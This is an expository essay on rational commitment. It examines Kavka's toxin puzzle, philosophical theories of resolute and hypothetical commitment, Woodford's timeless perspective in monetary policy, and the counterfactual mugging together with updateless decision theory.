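Kavka's contract forbids the player from creating extra incentives to drink, such as making a promise to someone who would never release them from it, signing away all their assets to a political party they dislike if they don't drink, or hiring a killer to punish them for not drinking. It also forbids hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the terms. There is no record of earlier players winning only when they drank. As midnight approaches, the player grits their teeth and mutters "I will drink that toxin", but this doesn't produce the intention either.

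Kavka concludes that an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for the act, so people cannot form one whenever they like. The player has no reason to drink and a good reason not to. Kavka also concludes that someone can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it. The million-dollar prize gives the player a reason to intend to drink, but it is the wrong kind of reason, just as a cash prize for believing that it is raining is not evidence of rain.

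According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, most philosophers, though not all, agree that an ordinary rational agent couldn't form the intention to drink the toxin just by deciding to. Mele, in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, asks what would follow if someone could. If a player formed the intention only because of the prize and then drank because of the intention, they would have acted intentionally without any reason for the act. Philosophers could then no longer define an intentional act as one done for a reason.

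### Gauthier: keep a commitment that has left you better off

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) argues that the player can form the intention to drink the toxin because drinking it would be rational. He starts with a story, adapted from Hume, about two farmers. One farmer's crops ripen next week and his neighbour's a week later, and each would do better with the other's help. The first farmer is about to retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect. If he considers only the consequences of each act, he will have no reason to return his neighbour's help after receiving it. He can foresee this, so he can't sincerely assure his neighbour that he will return it, and he is too poor a liar to give a convincing false assurance. He ends up harvesting alone.

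Gauthier concludes that we should judge a way of deliberating by all its effects for the agent, including the acts it makes possible. A farmer whose way of deliberating would lead him to return the help can sincerely assure his neighbor that he will, and so get his crops in. On this view, an act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it, even if some other act would have better consequences at the time.

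An opponent could accept that deliberating this way is beneficial and still call the later act irrational. Beliefs seem to offer a parallel, since a false belief can be useful. Gauthier replies that beliefs are judged by their truth, which doesn't depend on how people reason, and he sees no reason to think that single acts have a similar independent standard. A causal decision theorist thinks they do, because an act can be judged by whether it has the best available consequences, so Gauthier's reply clarifies the disagreement more than it resolves it.

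Gauthier doesn't think people should keep every commitment. Someone who rashly promises to meet an acquaintance, forgetting that they need the time to prepare for an important interview, should break the promise. But it would be too lax to keep only the commitments that were the best one could have made. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for something the seller would have given up for $50. If buyers thought it rational to withdraw whenever they found that they had offered too much, sellers would have little reason to trust them. Gauthier therefore has the agent compare two things when the time comes to act:

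1. How well its life can go if it keeps the commitment.
2. How well its life would have gone if it had made no such commitment.

The agent should keep the commitment if doing so leaves them at least as well off as they would have been had they never made it. In the toxin puzzle, drinking leaves the player with $990,000, compared with $0 if they had never formed the intention, so they should drink. Spohn, who applies his reflexive graphs to this puzzle too, also defends drinking.

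To support this conclusion, Gauthier supposes that the billionaire would accept a physical restraint as proof of intention. The player could spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube set to release the toxin into their mouth at eight in the morning. Most people would put up with that for a million dollars. Deciding to drink would earn the same money without the miserable night, so Gauthier thinks it must be rational too. *On the Rationalist Solution to Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* (2009) sets out a further assumption that such a solution requires, that if it is rational for me to drink, I can intend to drink. The couch example doesn't show that drinking is rational, so Gauthier has to rely on his claim that we should judge ways of deliberating instead of single acts.

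Gauthier's test differs from the two-step rule in the first section because it requires a commitment that the agent really made, and because it relies on what the agent knows when acting. Suppose the billionaire instead offers a 50% chance of $2,000,000 for an intention at midnight, with the draw before breakfast. Judged beforehand, forming the intention and drinking whatever happens is worth 0.5 × $2,000,000 − $10,000 = $990,000. But if the player loses the draw, drinking leaves them $10,000 worse off than if they had never committed themselves, so by Gauthier's test they shouldn't drink. They can foresee this at midnight, so the only intention they can form is to drink if they win. If the contract requires an intention to drink win or lose, they don't qualify for the draw. The two-step rule, judged from before the draw, requires them to drink even after losing.

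Gauthier had earlier held a view closer to that rule. Parfit (2001) describes someone whose only protection from a bully is to become the kind of person who ignores threats. In a momentary lapse, the bully threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. On Gauthier's earlier view, it was rational to ignore the threat and die, because the disposition to ignore threats was the best one to have. According to Parfit, Gauthier accepted this result but later required that acquiring the disposition must have made the agent's life go better. The revised view is easier to believe, but it gives up the ex ante standard that the retrospective rule depends on.

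### McClennen and the gambler

Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), calls his alternative resolute choice. A resolute agent finds the plan with the highest expected utility, resolves to follow it, and later chooses each act because the plan includes it. Greene compares the resolution to dropping an anchor in time. The agent later acts according to how good the plan was when it made the resolution. A resolute player would therefore resolve tonight to drink the toxin and drink it tomorrow.

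McClennen also has to explain why tomorrow's self should cooperate. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, he answers that the later self isn't completely independent of the earlier one, whose rule shapes its preferences, and that it has an incentive to keep the resolution when being resolute leads to the best result. That incentive is hard to find in the toxin puzzle. Tomorrow's self is better off for belonging to a resolute person, but by the afternoon it already has the money, and it can save $10,000 by not drinking the toxin. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare raise a different worry, that strong resoluteness leaves the agent too little to do when it acts and makes it resemble a machine locked into a plan.

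Ferrero (2006), in *Three Ways of Spilling Ink Tomorrow*, asks how a resolution could bind anyone. He takes up Sartre's example of a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop. Back at the table, the gambler finds that his resolution is now just a memory and that nothing prevents him from playing. He hasn't yet given in to anything, so this isn't weakness of will. He has noticed that if he made the resolution by will alone, he can undo it the same way. McClennen admits that this seems possible.

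Ferrero's title comes from an example in which a philosopher wants to spill ink during tomorrow's lecture to illustrate a point. She could take a pill that will make her arm jerk at the right moment, in which case she won't be choosing to spill it. She could hire someone to kill her if she doesn't spill it, in which case she will choose to, but mainly to stay alive. Or she could simply decide to spill it. Ferrero argues that a genuine decision relies on the reasons for the act still holding when the time comes. Tomorrow she can act on her memory of having thought the matter through, because spilling the ink will still illustrate her point. He rejects the idea that deciding creates a reason out of nothing.

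On this account, the player's reason for intending to drink the toxin expires at midnight, and there was never a reason to drink it, so no reason remains in the afternoon. People who take pride in always keeping promises to themselves would have a reason to drink, but Kavka stipulates that the player isn't like that.

One possible reply to Ferrero is that a real decision removes the agent's alternatives. Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, attributes this view to Scott Shapiro and objects that it would cure weakness of will, since anyone who had really decided to do the right thing would then do it. The view would also explain only why the agent can't act differently, but the question is why it shouldn't.

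A commitment that nobody made avoids Ferrero's problem in one way, because the agent can't cancel it by an act of will if no such act created it. For the same reason, though, it can't get its authority from the agent's will, as a resolution is supposed to. The agent has to be motivated by the argument that the commitment would have been rational to make, and an agent who doubts that argument has no promise or resolution to motivate them instead.

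### Bratman: when to reopen a plan

Michael Bratman's theory of planning begins with people's limited time and attention. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (2009) says that people settle on partial plans in advance and fill them in as they go, which lets them organise their own activities and coordinate with others. Someone who has decided to attend a conference works out how to get there and stops considering a faculty meeting held on the same day. Plans can do this only if people don't keep reconsidering them. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman argues that people usually stick to their plans out of habit, without deliberating, and that whether it is rational to follow such habits depends partly on their consequences. He limits this principle so that it doesn't turn into following rules for their own sake.

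If people should reconsider a plan only when new information comes in, the player should drink, because nothing unexpected happens between midnight and the afternoon. But the reasons for making a habit of sticking to plans don't apply here. The player has all morning to think, the problem is simple, and nobody else is relying on them to drink.

Verbeek's modern Ulysses has a better reason to stick to a plan. On his way home to dinner he has to pass a bar called the Sirens, where his friends will call him in. He prefers to go home but expects to prefer the bar when he gets there, and he suspects his judgement will be less reliable then. So it makes sense for him to decide now and keep to the decision. By contrast, an 11-year-old boy who finds girls disgusting has no good reason to resolve to avoid them for life, because he can expect a real change in what is good for him.

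Verbeek argues that the reasons for adopting a plan can include some that don't apply to the planned act itself, such as avoiding a last-minute mistake. His argument for following through doesn't apply to the toxin puzzle, though the million dollars may seem to be a reason of this kind. The argument relies on Ulysses' distrust of his own later judgement, and the player has no reason to think that they will misjudge anything tomorrow afternoon.

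According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, Bratman adds a condition to separate cases like these. It is rational to stick to a resolution only if, at the end of the plan, the agent would be glad to have stuck to it and would regret having failed to. Ulysses will be glad if he goes home and sorry if he stays out. The player's resolution to drink fails both parts of the condition, because drinking would bring a day of pain for nothing and not drinking would leave them with a million dollars and no regrets. Knowing this in advance, the player can't form the intention to drink, so Bratman agrees with Kavka about the toxin while defending ordinary willpower.

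In Parfit's hitchhiker, the condition also gives the opposite result from the retrospective rule. Looking back at the end of the day, a traveller who has paid can see that keeping the $1,000 would have left them richer and still alive.

### Actual and hypothetical commitments

Greene changes the puzzle so that the billionaire pays if he predicts at midnight that the player will drink. This makes it a version of Newcomb's problem, because the prize now depends on a forecast of the act. In Kavka's version, Greene argues, an agent that maximises expected utility at each moment has no special difficulty. Before midnight it should acquire the intention if it can, and after midnight it should drop it. This argument is too quick, because an agent who expects to drop the intention can't acquire it in the ordinary way, which is Kavka's point. But Greene is right that the original billionaire rewards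 only the intention, not drinking or a forecast of drinking. Someone who got the intention from a bump on the head could drop it the next morning without losing the prize.

Greene calls theories like McClennen's *actual-commitment theories*, because they require agents to keep the plans they have actually adopted. Gauthier's test works the same way. These theories fail when the agent gets no warning, because an agent who never had a chance to resolve anything has no resolution to keep. Suppose the player first hears of the toxin on the afternoon itself, when they learn that a million dollars is already in their account because a billionaire predicted the night before that they would drink if asked. Greene credits such cases to Chrisoula Andreou, who calls them "Newxin puzzles".

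Under a *hypothetical-commitment theory*, agents should keep the plans they would have adopted. The two-step rule is one such theory. McClennen came close to this idea in a footnote that Greene quotes. He wanted to leave open the possibility of an agent considering "what one would have resolved to do" if it had thought about the matter, but he didn't develop the idea.

Christopher Meacham developed a theory of this kind in 2010, though he didn't explicitly endorse it. In his cohesive decision theory, an agent follows the strategy that looks best by its initial credences, the probabilities it would assign before getting any evidence. Greene objects that an agent without evidence doesn't know what day it is, so it can't tell whether a forecast of its behavior has already been made. Suppose a nearly perfect predictor gives $1,000,000 to people it predicts will later give up $1,000. A strategy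 of giving up the $1,000 helps only if the forecast is still to come. If the agent's initial probability of that is below about 0.1%, the theory implies that the agent should keep the $1,000. If the probability is 50%, the agent should give up any sum below $500,000 but no more. Greene thinks the date of a forecast shouldn't make this difference.

His own theory, inceptive maximisation, evaluates the agent's choice from an earlier time instead of removing its evidence. An agent should do A now if A is part of the plan that would have maximised expected utility at the beginning. The agent uses its present utilities and can take account of what it has since learned about the situation. For example, a traveller who discovers that the driver was picking people at random has no reason to pay.

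Greene chooses the beginning because intermediate vantage points can conflict. Suppose one predictor gives the agent $1,000,000 if he expects it to refuse $1,000, while an earlier, more generous predictor gives it $1,000,000,000 if she expects it to accept. Both are right 90% of the time. Before either forecast, the two plans have these values:

Accepting: 0.9 × $1,000,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $900,101,000

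Refusing: 0.1 × $1,000,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $100,900,000

After the first forecast but before the second, refusing is the better plan, because the billion is already settled. An agent told to follow whatever plan was best at some earlier time would therefore have to both accept and refuse. If the agent instead follows the plan that was best before both forecasts, the only answer is to accept.

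"The beginning" could mean the start of the agent's life, but then a forecast made a minute before birth would count differently from one made a minute after. Greene therefore prefers the beginning of everything. This settles which vantage point to use, but an agent may then have to give something up because of a forecast made centuries before it existed, which no commitment of its own could have influenced. Greene offers the theory as a template for a formal one, which would have to specify which of the agent's present beliefs to carry back to the beginning.

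The next table applies each theory to two situations. In the first, the player somehow had the intention at midnight and now has the money. In the second, the player faces Andreou's version and never intended anything.

| Theory | Kavka's puzzle, with the intention in place | Newxin puzzle, with no earlier intention |
|---|---|---|
| Kavka | Don't drink | Don't drink |
| Gauthier | Drink | Don't drink |
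| McClennen | Drink | Don't drink, unless hypothetical resolutions count |
| Bratman | Don't drink | Don't drink |
| Inceptive maximisation | Don't drink | Drink |

Gauthier's test and inceptive maximisation give opposite answers in both columns. Gauthier wants people to honour the intentions they have formed. Greene cares about which acts other people could have predicted, so whether the player actually intended to drink doesn't affect whether they have a reason to drink.

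### The view that only the present counts

The philosopher Brian Hedden holds that what an agent should rationally do at a given time depends only on its beliefs and desires at that time, a view he calls time-slice rationality. On this view, people should treat their past decisions much as they would treat someone else's. A past decision can provide evidence, because a person may remember thinking carefully about a question they now have no time to reconsider, but it doesn't oblige them to follow it. The player remembers intending to drink the toxin, but they formed that intention to get the money, so the memory is no evidence that drinking is a good idea.

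Hinchman, in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, sees the force of this position. He finds it hard to understand how an earlier intention could make an act rational if the agent would drop the intention on reconsidering, since the agent's perspective when acting seems to be what matters. His solution is that people who commit themselves expect to be "swept along" by their part in a story about their own lives. This fits someone finishing a long climb better than someone drinking the toxin after being paid. *Resolution and Resolve* rejects the moment-by-moment picture, which it says philosophers have adopted too uncritically from economics, but it doesn't offer a full argument.

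Time-slice rationality is a bigger problem for theories that appeal to actual commitments than for those that appeal to hypothetical ones. Suppose two players have identical beliefs and desires, but one made a resolution last night and the other only seems to remember making one. McClennen has to treat them differently, which Hedden's time-slice principle forbids. A hypothetical-commitment theory can treat them alike, because it asks what would have been rational at an earlier time, and each player can answer that from their present beliefs. Greene notes that Meacham's formula, stated accurately, would use what the agent currently thinks its initial credences might have been. So Hedden's principle doesn't by itself rule out the retrospective rule. Rejecting the rule also requires the claim that agents should weigh outcomes by how probable they are now, and Greene denies this present-directedness.

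Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, gives a reason to be careful about the phrase "the plan it would have been rational to choose". In his example, there are two boxes, a transparent one that is empty and an opaque one in which a predictor puts $100 if he expects the player to take only that box. The player can take one box, take both, or let a coin decide, and the predictor foresees everything except how the coin lands. Before opening the opaque box, the player has to bet on whether the predictor foresaw how many boxes they took. A bet that he did wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that he didn't wins $75 or loses $25.

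If the player makes the two choices separately, the form of CDT that Schwarz considers recommends taking one box and then betting that the forecast was right, for a total of $125. But if the player has to choose both steps at once, settling on that plan makes them sure that the box contains $100, and they would then do better to take both boxes and bet that the forecast was wrong, for $175. The only plan they would still favor after settling on it is to toss the coin and bet that the forecast was wrong, which is worth $75 on average. So the plan that is rational to choose as a whole is worth $50 less than the one that is rational to carry out one step at a time. A player who could bind their later choice should decline to do so.

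Schwarz explains that control over both choices makes it more likely that the predictor has left the player with bad options. His planner chooses after the forecast. If we instead apply the two-step rule as if choosing before the forecast, the policy of taking one box and betting that the forecast was right is worth $125, more than any other, because the predictor responds to the policy. So when we ask which whole plan an agent would have chosen, we also have to specify when it would have chosen and what could still have responded to its choice.

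If the only options in the toxin puzzle are to intend to drink the toxin and then drink it, or to do neither, it is rational to choose the first plan, which is worth $990,000. But by causal standards it isn't rational to drink it. Schwarz's game also separates plans from acts, but there the player can take a box without having settled how to bet. In the toxin puzzle the first step is intending to drink, so a player who knows that they won't drink can't begin.

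## Central banks: policy from a timeless perspective

Central banks constantly face a problem similar to the one posed by Kavka's imaginary billionaire. A bank gains if people believe its promise of low inflation, but once they do, it can gain more by breaking the promise. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed such problems in 1977. A plan is time-inconsistent if the planner will later want to depart from it even though nothing unexpected has happened. Unlike Strotz's impatient consumer, the bank still has the same goals, but it can no longer influence what people expected.

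Suppose firms and workers set prices and wages at the start of each year based on the inflation they expect. Each percentage point of inflation above what they expected raises output by 1%. The central bank wants zero inflation and output 1% above normal. Its loss is the square of inflation plus twice the square of the gap between output and its target.

| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output above normal | Loss |
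|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public trusts the bank, which keeps its promise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2 |
| Public trusts the bank, which breaks its promise | 0% | 0.67% | 0.67% | 0.67 |
| Public foresees that the bank will break its promise | 2% | 2% | 0% | 6 |

People who understand the bank's position won't trust it. They will expect 2% inflation, because the bank would want to exceed any lower expectation. The bank then gets the inflation without the extra output. Keeping its promise at that stage would be even worse, because zero inflation would push output 2% below normal and raise the loss to 18.

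### Responding to a shock

A bank could escape this trap by giving up its wish for extra output. Svensson and Woodford (2003), in *Implementing Optimal Policy through Inflation-Forecast Targeting*, explain why it would still respond badly to shocks if it decided afresh each period. The standard model describes inflation like this:

π(t) = βE[π(t+1)] + κx(t) + u(t)

Here π(t) is inflation in period *t*, not a policy as in earlier formulas. E[π(t+1)] is the inflation people expect next period, and *x*(*t*) is the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level. The discount factor β is slightly below 1, κ measures how strongly output affects inflation, and *u*(*t*) is a temporary shock to costs. Expected inflation matters because firms can't change their prices all the time, so they set them partly for the future. The bank tries to minimise the expected value of:

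Loss = Σ βᵗ × [π(t)² + λx(t)²]

The weight λ says how much it cares about output compared with inflation.

Under discretion, the bank chooses again each period and takes expectations as given. The best it can do is:

π(t) = −(λ/κ)x(t)

A bank that can commit itself to a plan will also count the plan's effect on expectations. Inflation in period *t* affects prices in that period, but it also affects prices in period *t*−1, because firms anticipate it. Counting both effects adds the previous output gap to the formula:

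π(t) = −(λ/κ)(x(t) − x(t−1))

In the first period of the plan, the bank uses the discretionary formula instead, because people formed their earlier expectations before the plan existed.

Suppose, for example, that β = 1, κ = 1 and λ = 2. A shock of 4 hits in quarter 0, after a quarter with no output gap, and no further shocks follow.

| Quarter | Discretion: output gap | Discretion: inflation | Commitment: output gap | Commitment: inflation |
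|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.33 | 2.67 | −1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.25 |
| Total loss, all quarters | 10.67 | | 8 | |

The committed bank keeps output below normal after the shock has passed, which makes prices fall. Firms that expect prices to fall raise their own by less in quarter 0, so the bank gets lower inflation in that quarter with a smaller drop in output.

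In quarter 1, the bank has already had this benefit. The rest of the plan will bring it a loss of 2, which it could avoid entirely by letting output return to normal at once. The player in the toxin puzzle is in the same position once the money has arrived.

A bank can also do worse than under discretion if it plans as if it were committed but replans each quarter. In the example, it would accept a gap of only −1 in quarter 0, counting on firms to expect falling prices. But firms would foresee that it would drop the plan in quarter 1, so inflation in quarter 0 would be 3 and the total loss 11. Woodford (1999), in *How Should Monetary Policy Be Conducted in an Era of Price Stability?*, found the same ordering with values estimated for the American economy. The expected loss was 0.65 under commitment, 0.84 under discretion and 0.85 under this mixture of the two.

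### Acting as if the commitment were old

The exception for the first period is awkward. The economist Lars Svensson asked why "period zero" should be special, since any date could serve as the start of a plan. If the bank in the example again wanted output 1% above normal, its best new commitment would start with output 0.5% above normal and inflation at 1%, and both figures would halve each quarter. In effect, it would surprise the public one last time and promise never to do so again. If it reconsidered the plan a year later, the same reasoning would lead it to surprise the public again and repeat the promise.

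Woodford proposes that the bank adopt "the pattern of behavior to which it would have wished to commit itself" at a date far in the past, which he calls the timeless perspective. In the model, the bank uses the commitment formula in the first period too, as if it had made the commitment long ago. A bank that recalculates its plan from this perspective will get the same plan each time, unless its goals or its understanding of the economy change.

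Suppose the bank in the example responded to the shock with discretion and adopts the timeless perspective the next morning. If it made the best new commitment instead, output would return to normal and inflation to zero at once, and its loss from then on would be 0. But a bank that had committed itself long ago would now be in quarter 1 of the committed plan, with output 0.5% below normal and prices falling. If the bank in the example does the same, it acts on a hypothetical precommitment, like the general who stands his ground after the enemy has attacked, and suffers a loss of 2. Firms did not expect this when they set last quarter's prices, and the bank can no longer lower those prices.

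The example also shows that the commitment formula is ambiguous. It refers to the previous output gap, which was −1.33 under discretion but would have been −1 under an old commitment. If the bank uses the actual gap, it has to reduce output by 0.67% instead of 0.5%, and its loss is 3.56 instead of 2. Woodford gives several versions of the rule that give the same policy once a bank has followed one of them for a long time. They can give different policies on the day a bank adopts them, and the idea of an old commitment doesn't by itself determine which one to use.

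Woodford compares the imaginary commitment to the imaginary contract in John Rawls's theory of justice, where fair terms are the ones people would have agreed to in an "original position". He also distinguishes it from the bank's actual promises. A bank that learns its old model was wrong should work out what it would have wished to commit to given what it knows now, and ignore forecasts it published using the old model. Greene's inceptive maximisation similarly lets agents use what they have since learned about their situation. Under both theories, the agent disregards only the fact that it is too late to influence someone's expectations.

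### Is the rule as good as it sounds?

Sauer (2010) distinguishes in *Discretion Rather Than Rules?* two ways in which an ordinary commitment is time-inconsistent. The bank can always gain for a while by switching to discretion, and if it repeats its original calculation later, it will get a different plan. The timeless perspective removes only the second problem. This is why Giannoni and Woodford (2002) can say in *Optimal Interest-Rate Rules* that committing to a rule chosen from this perspective need not imply time-inconsistent policy, while Dennis (2008) says in *When is Discretion Superior to Timeless Perspective Policymaking?* that timeless policies are not time-consistent in Kydland and Prescott's sense.

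Dennis compares policies by their expected losses from the bank's actual starting point. With his parameter values, the best new commitment does 4.3% better than discretion. The timeless rule does equally well if the previous output gap was zero, but worse than discretion if that gap was more than about 0.5% in either direction.

The earlier example shows why. If a bank inherits an output gap of *g* and then faces a shock of 4, its loss is 8 + 2*g*² under the timeless rule and 10.67 under discretion. Discretion is therefore better for this one shock if the inherited gap exceeds about 1.15. However, the extra loss of 2*g*² arises only once, while the timeless rule reduces the loss from every shock of this size by 2.67. A bank that inherits a gap of 2 would make up the extra loss over three such shocks. Dennis's calculation already includes the reductions from later shocks, with a small discount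 for delay, and discretion still produces a smaller loss from some starting points.

He also averages over the output gaps a bank is likely to inherit. On this measure, discretion is more likely to do better when output has little effect on inflation (a low κ) and when the bank cares a lot about output (a high λ). With a low κ, the bank has to move output a long way to control inflation, so keeping its old commitments causes large losses.

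Petrella, Rossi and Santoro, in *Discretion vs Timeless Perspective under Model-Consistent Stabilization Objectives*, reply that discretion is unlikely to outperform the timeless perspective if the loss function is derived from household welfare rather than from weights chosen for convenience. Dennis had considered the small λ that such a function usually implies and still found cases where discretion does better if κ is low enough. They disagree partly about which parameter values are realistic.

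A defender of the timeless perspective can also reject the comparison, because Dennis judges policies from today and, under Woodford's rule, the bank should not choose from that standpoint. Two-boxers and one-boxers disagree in the same way about whether to compare players who face the same boxes. But Dennis's question is still fair for a bank that hasn't yet adopted the rule, since he sees no clear reason why it should commit to a policy worse than one it already has available.

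Some critics accept a timeless standard and argue that Woodford's rule doesn't meet it. *A Timeless Perspective on Optimality in Forward-Looking Rational Expectations Models* (Blake 2001) compares policies by their average long-run performance and finds that the timeless rule doesn't always beat a time-consistent alternative. Sauer proves that discretion has the lower average loss if β is small enough. When β = 0, firms ignore future inflation, so the bank gains nothing by keeping output low after a shock, but the timeless rule still requires it.

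Blake also derives a rule with the best possible long-run average. In the standard model, it replaces *x*(*t*−1) with β*x*(*t*−1):

π(t) = −(λ/κ)(x(t) − βx(t−1))

The difference comes from how the imaginary bank in the past weights different periods. Woodford's bank discounts the future, so it cares more about the years just after its commitment than about the distant period in which the real bank acts. A bank that gave every period equal weight would choose Blake's rule. Defining a vantage point therefore requires a weighting of outcomes as well as a date. Jensen and McCallum (2010), in *Optimal Continuation versus the Timeless Perspective in Monetary Policy*, likewise argue that a bank can adopt a policy that it will keep endorsing and that gives better average results than Woodford's rule.

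Blake's rule improves only slightly on the timeless rule at ordinary parameter values. In Sauer's main example (β = 0.99, κ = 0.02, λ = 0.0625), with a shock variance of 1, the average loss is 0.994 under discretion and 0.932 under the timeless rule. Blake's rule lowers the loss under the timeless rule by only about 0.04%. McCallum and Nelson (2004), in *Timeless perspective vs. discretionary monetary policy in forward-looking models*, found that the timeless rule did at least as well as discretion on average in every case they examined. The objection therefore matters more for the theory than for a central bank, because it shows that "what one would have wished to commit to" can have more than one reasonable meaning even in a very simple model.

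### The public in the predictor's place

The public's expectations correspond to the predictor in Newcomb's problem, and the case for commitment works only if they respond to how the bank decides. Woodford accepts that if people just averaged past inflation, whatever the bank's policy, the bank would lose nothing by choosing afresh each period (discretion). Similarly, a TDT agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor bases its prediction on the agent's nationality. But the public doesn't need to predict very well, because even partial credibility makes discretion worse than the best commitment.

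Central banks also face the choice repeatedly. Woodford argues that a bank doesn't have to fall back on discretion just because it faces no external penalty. He cites the economist Alan Blinder, who says that people usually deal with such problems through norms and reputations, and by "remembering that there are many tomorrows". Blinder also points out that central banks in most industrial countries brought inflation down in the 1980s, although their incentive to inflate hadn't obviously disappeared.

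This is good evidence that institutions can keep commitments, but it doesn't show that a hypothetical commitment gives them a reason to act on it, because these banks also had reputations to protect. A bank in its last quarter before closing has no reputation to protect, like the general in his last battle. If a shock hit in the previous quarter, the bank should still hold output down under the timeless rule, although no later expectations depend on it, whereas under CDT it should let output recover.

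Woodford discusses a more realistic case in which reputation helps less. When interest rates have fallen to zero, a central bank can't cut them further to revive a weak economy, but it can promise to allow extra inflation after the recovery. If people believe this, they will spend more now. Once the economy has recovered, though, the bank will prefer to return to its usual target. Because such crises are rare, people have little past conduct by which to judge the bank, and they may doubt that it cares about having a good reputation when the next one comes.

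Woodford therefore recommends that banks adopt a suitable rule before a crisis, so that people have already seen them follow it. One example is a target for the price level instead of the inflation rate. If prices fall below the target, people can expect the bank to raise them later. In the shock example, prices rise by 2% and then gradually fall by the same amount, as such a target would require. So in the case most like a single meeting with a predictor, Woodford relies on an actual commitment that the public can observe.

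According to Dennis, Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, has used the timeless perspective to construct its published interest-rate forecasts. But Clerc and Boianovsky (2026), in *Michael Woodford's Interest & Prices after 20 years*, find that central banks have not so far endorsed Woodford's larger proposal, which is to commit explicitly to a rule that makes policy depend on past conditions.

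## The counterfactual mugging: paying when the reward can no longer come

Parfit's hitchhiker pays after being rescued, and the player in the toxin puzzle decides whether to drink the toxin when the million dollars is already in the bank. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes an agent who would pay and get nothing.

Omega, whom the agent knows to be completely honest, says that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks the agent for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, provided Omega predicted that the agent would pay on tails. The agent had never heard of the game before and will never meet Omega again. Should the agent pay?

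Judged before the toss, and assuming that Omega never errs, the two policies have these expected values:

Paying on tails: 0.5 × −$100 + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

Refusing on tails: $0

Once the coin has landed, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so CDT and EDT both recommend refusing. LessWrong's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that both would have favoured the deal beforehand. With advance warning, the agent could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused. The two-step rule evaluates the choice from before the toss, so it requires the agent to pay. If Omega predicts payers and refusers equally well, paying is the better policy at any accuracy above 50.5%.

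The general who never burned his bridge was in a similar position, because his reason to stand came from the attacks that a firm character would have prevented. But an attack was more likely if the scouts thought he would run, whereas the agent's character doesn't affect how Omega's coin lands. In the hitchhiker case, a very accurate driver leaves nearly all refusers in the desert, so hardly any of them get the chance to cheat her. Omega asks refusers for money as often as payers, however accurate it is, and every refuser it asks keeps the $100.

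This changes the argument that payers end up richer. Of 1,000 payers, about 500 get $10,000 and about 500 lose $100, so they still do better on average. But everyone who actually hands money to Omega ends up poorer, while nearly every one-boxer in Newcomb's problem gets a million dollars. Nesov asks whether giving up the $100 can count as winning. By Gauthier's test it can't, since the agent would have been better off if it had never been willing to pay.

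### Updateless decision theory as a procedure

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposed a theory on which the agent pays. According to *Timeline of decision theory*, the post appeared in August 2009, five months after Nesov's, and described what people later called UDT, though it didn't use that name.

Dai imagines the agent as an algorithm S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and observations, and has to return an output Y. He treats the world as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. The agent doesn't know which program describes its world, so it works with a list of candidates, in the simplest case with a probability for each. It then chooses in three steps:

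1. For each possible output Y, it works out how all the programs on the list would run if S returned Y whenever it received X.
2. It multiplies the utility of each result by its probability and adds up the products.
3. It returns the output with the highest total.

The agent never deletes the programs that conflict with what it has observed. It can often ignore them, because many don't depend on what S returns for X, so they add the same amount to every total. In the mugging, though, the outcome on heads depends on what S returns when the coin lands tails.

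Dai models the case as a short program in which the agent starts with $100 and the coin has two equally weighted results. He makes heads the result on which Omega asks for money. With Nesov's labels, the calculation is:

| Output when asked on tails | Balance if tails | Balance if heads | Expected balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Paying is better by $4,950, the same figure as before. To fill in the third column, the agent has to work out how its output affects the result of Omega's forecasting program, a program the agent may be unable to run. Dai assumes the agent has a "mathematical intuition" for such questions and lists how to handle mathematical uncertainty as an open problem.

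An updateless agent can still learn from experience. In another of Dai's examples, someone draws balls from an urn that holds five red and five white ones, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the ball will be red. The answers are scored by a logarithmic rule, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The best policy is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. After one red ball has been drawn, the agent should say 4/9, as an agent that updates would. The two kinds of agent agree because each answer affects the score only in cases where the agent has seen that particular sequence of balls. They can disagree when an act in one situation affects what the agent gets in another, as paying on tails affects the prize on heads.

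In Dai's first version, the agent chooses an output only for the input it has received. That makes it hard for two copies with different inputs to coordinate, like the ones with the red and green lamps. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a later version in which the agent first scores every mapping *f* from inputs to outputs:

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*)

Each *E* is one way all the programs might run, and M(*f*, *E*) is the probability of *E* if the agent uses *f*. The agent finds the best mapping, *f*\*, before it considers its input, and then returns *f*\*(X). This is the two-step rule with the vantage point placed before all of the agent's observations.

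### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

Academic philosophers reached a similar theory by starting from a different puzzle. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) begins with a case from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden and lose 10 units. Taking one more piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one, so both CDT and EDT recommend accepting each piece, and Eve ends up with −9 units.

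Arntzenius and his colleagues respond that nothing is wrong with the theories, and that Eve just needs a way to bind herself to stop. Meacham objects that this describes a different problem, in which Eve has more options. He argues that a theory that leads unbound agents to disaster is still worse than one that doesn't. To show that theories of the second kind exist, he constructs one that recommends whatever the agent would have bound itself to do.

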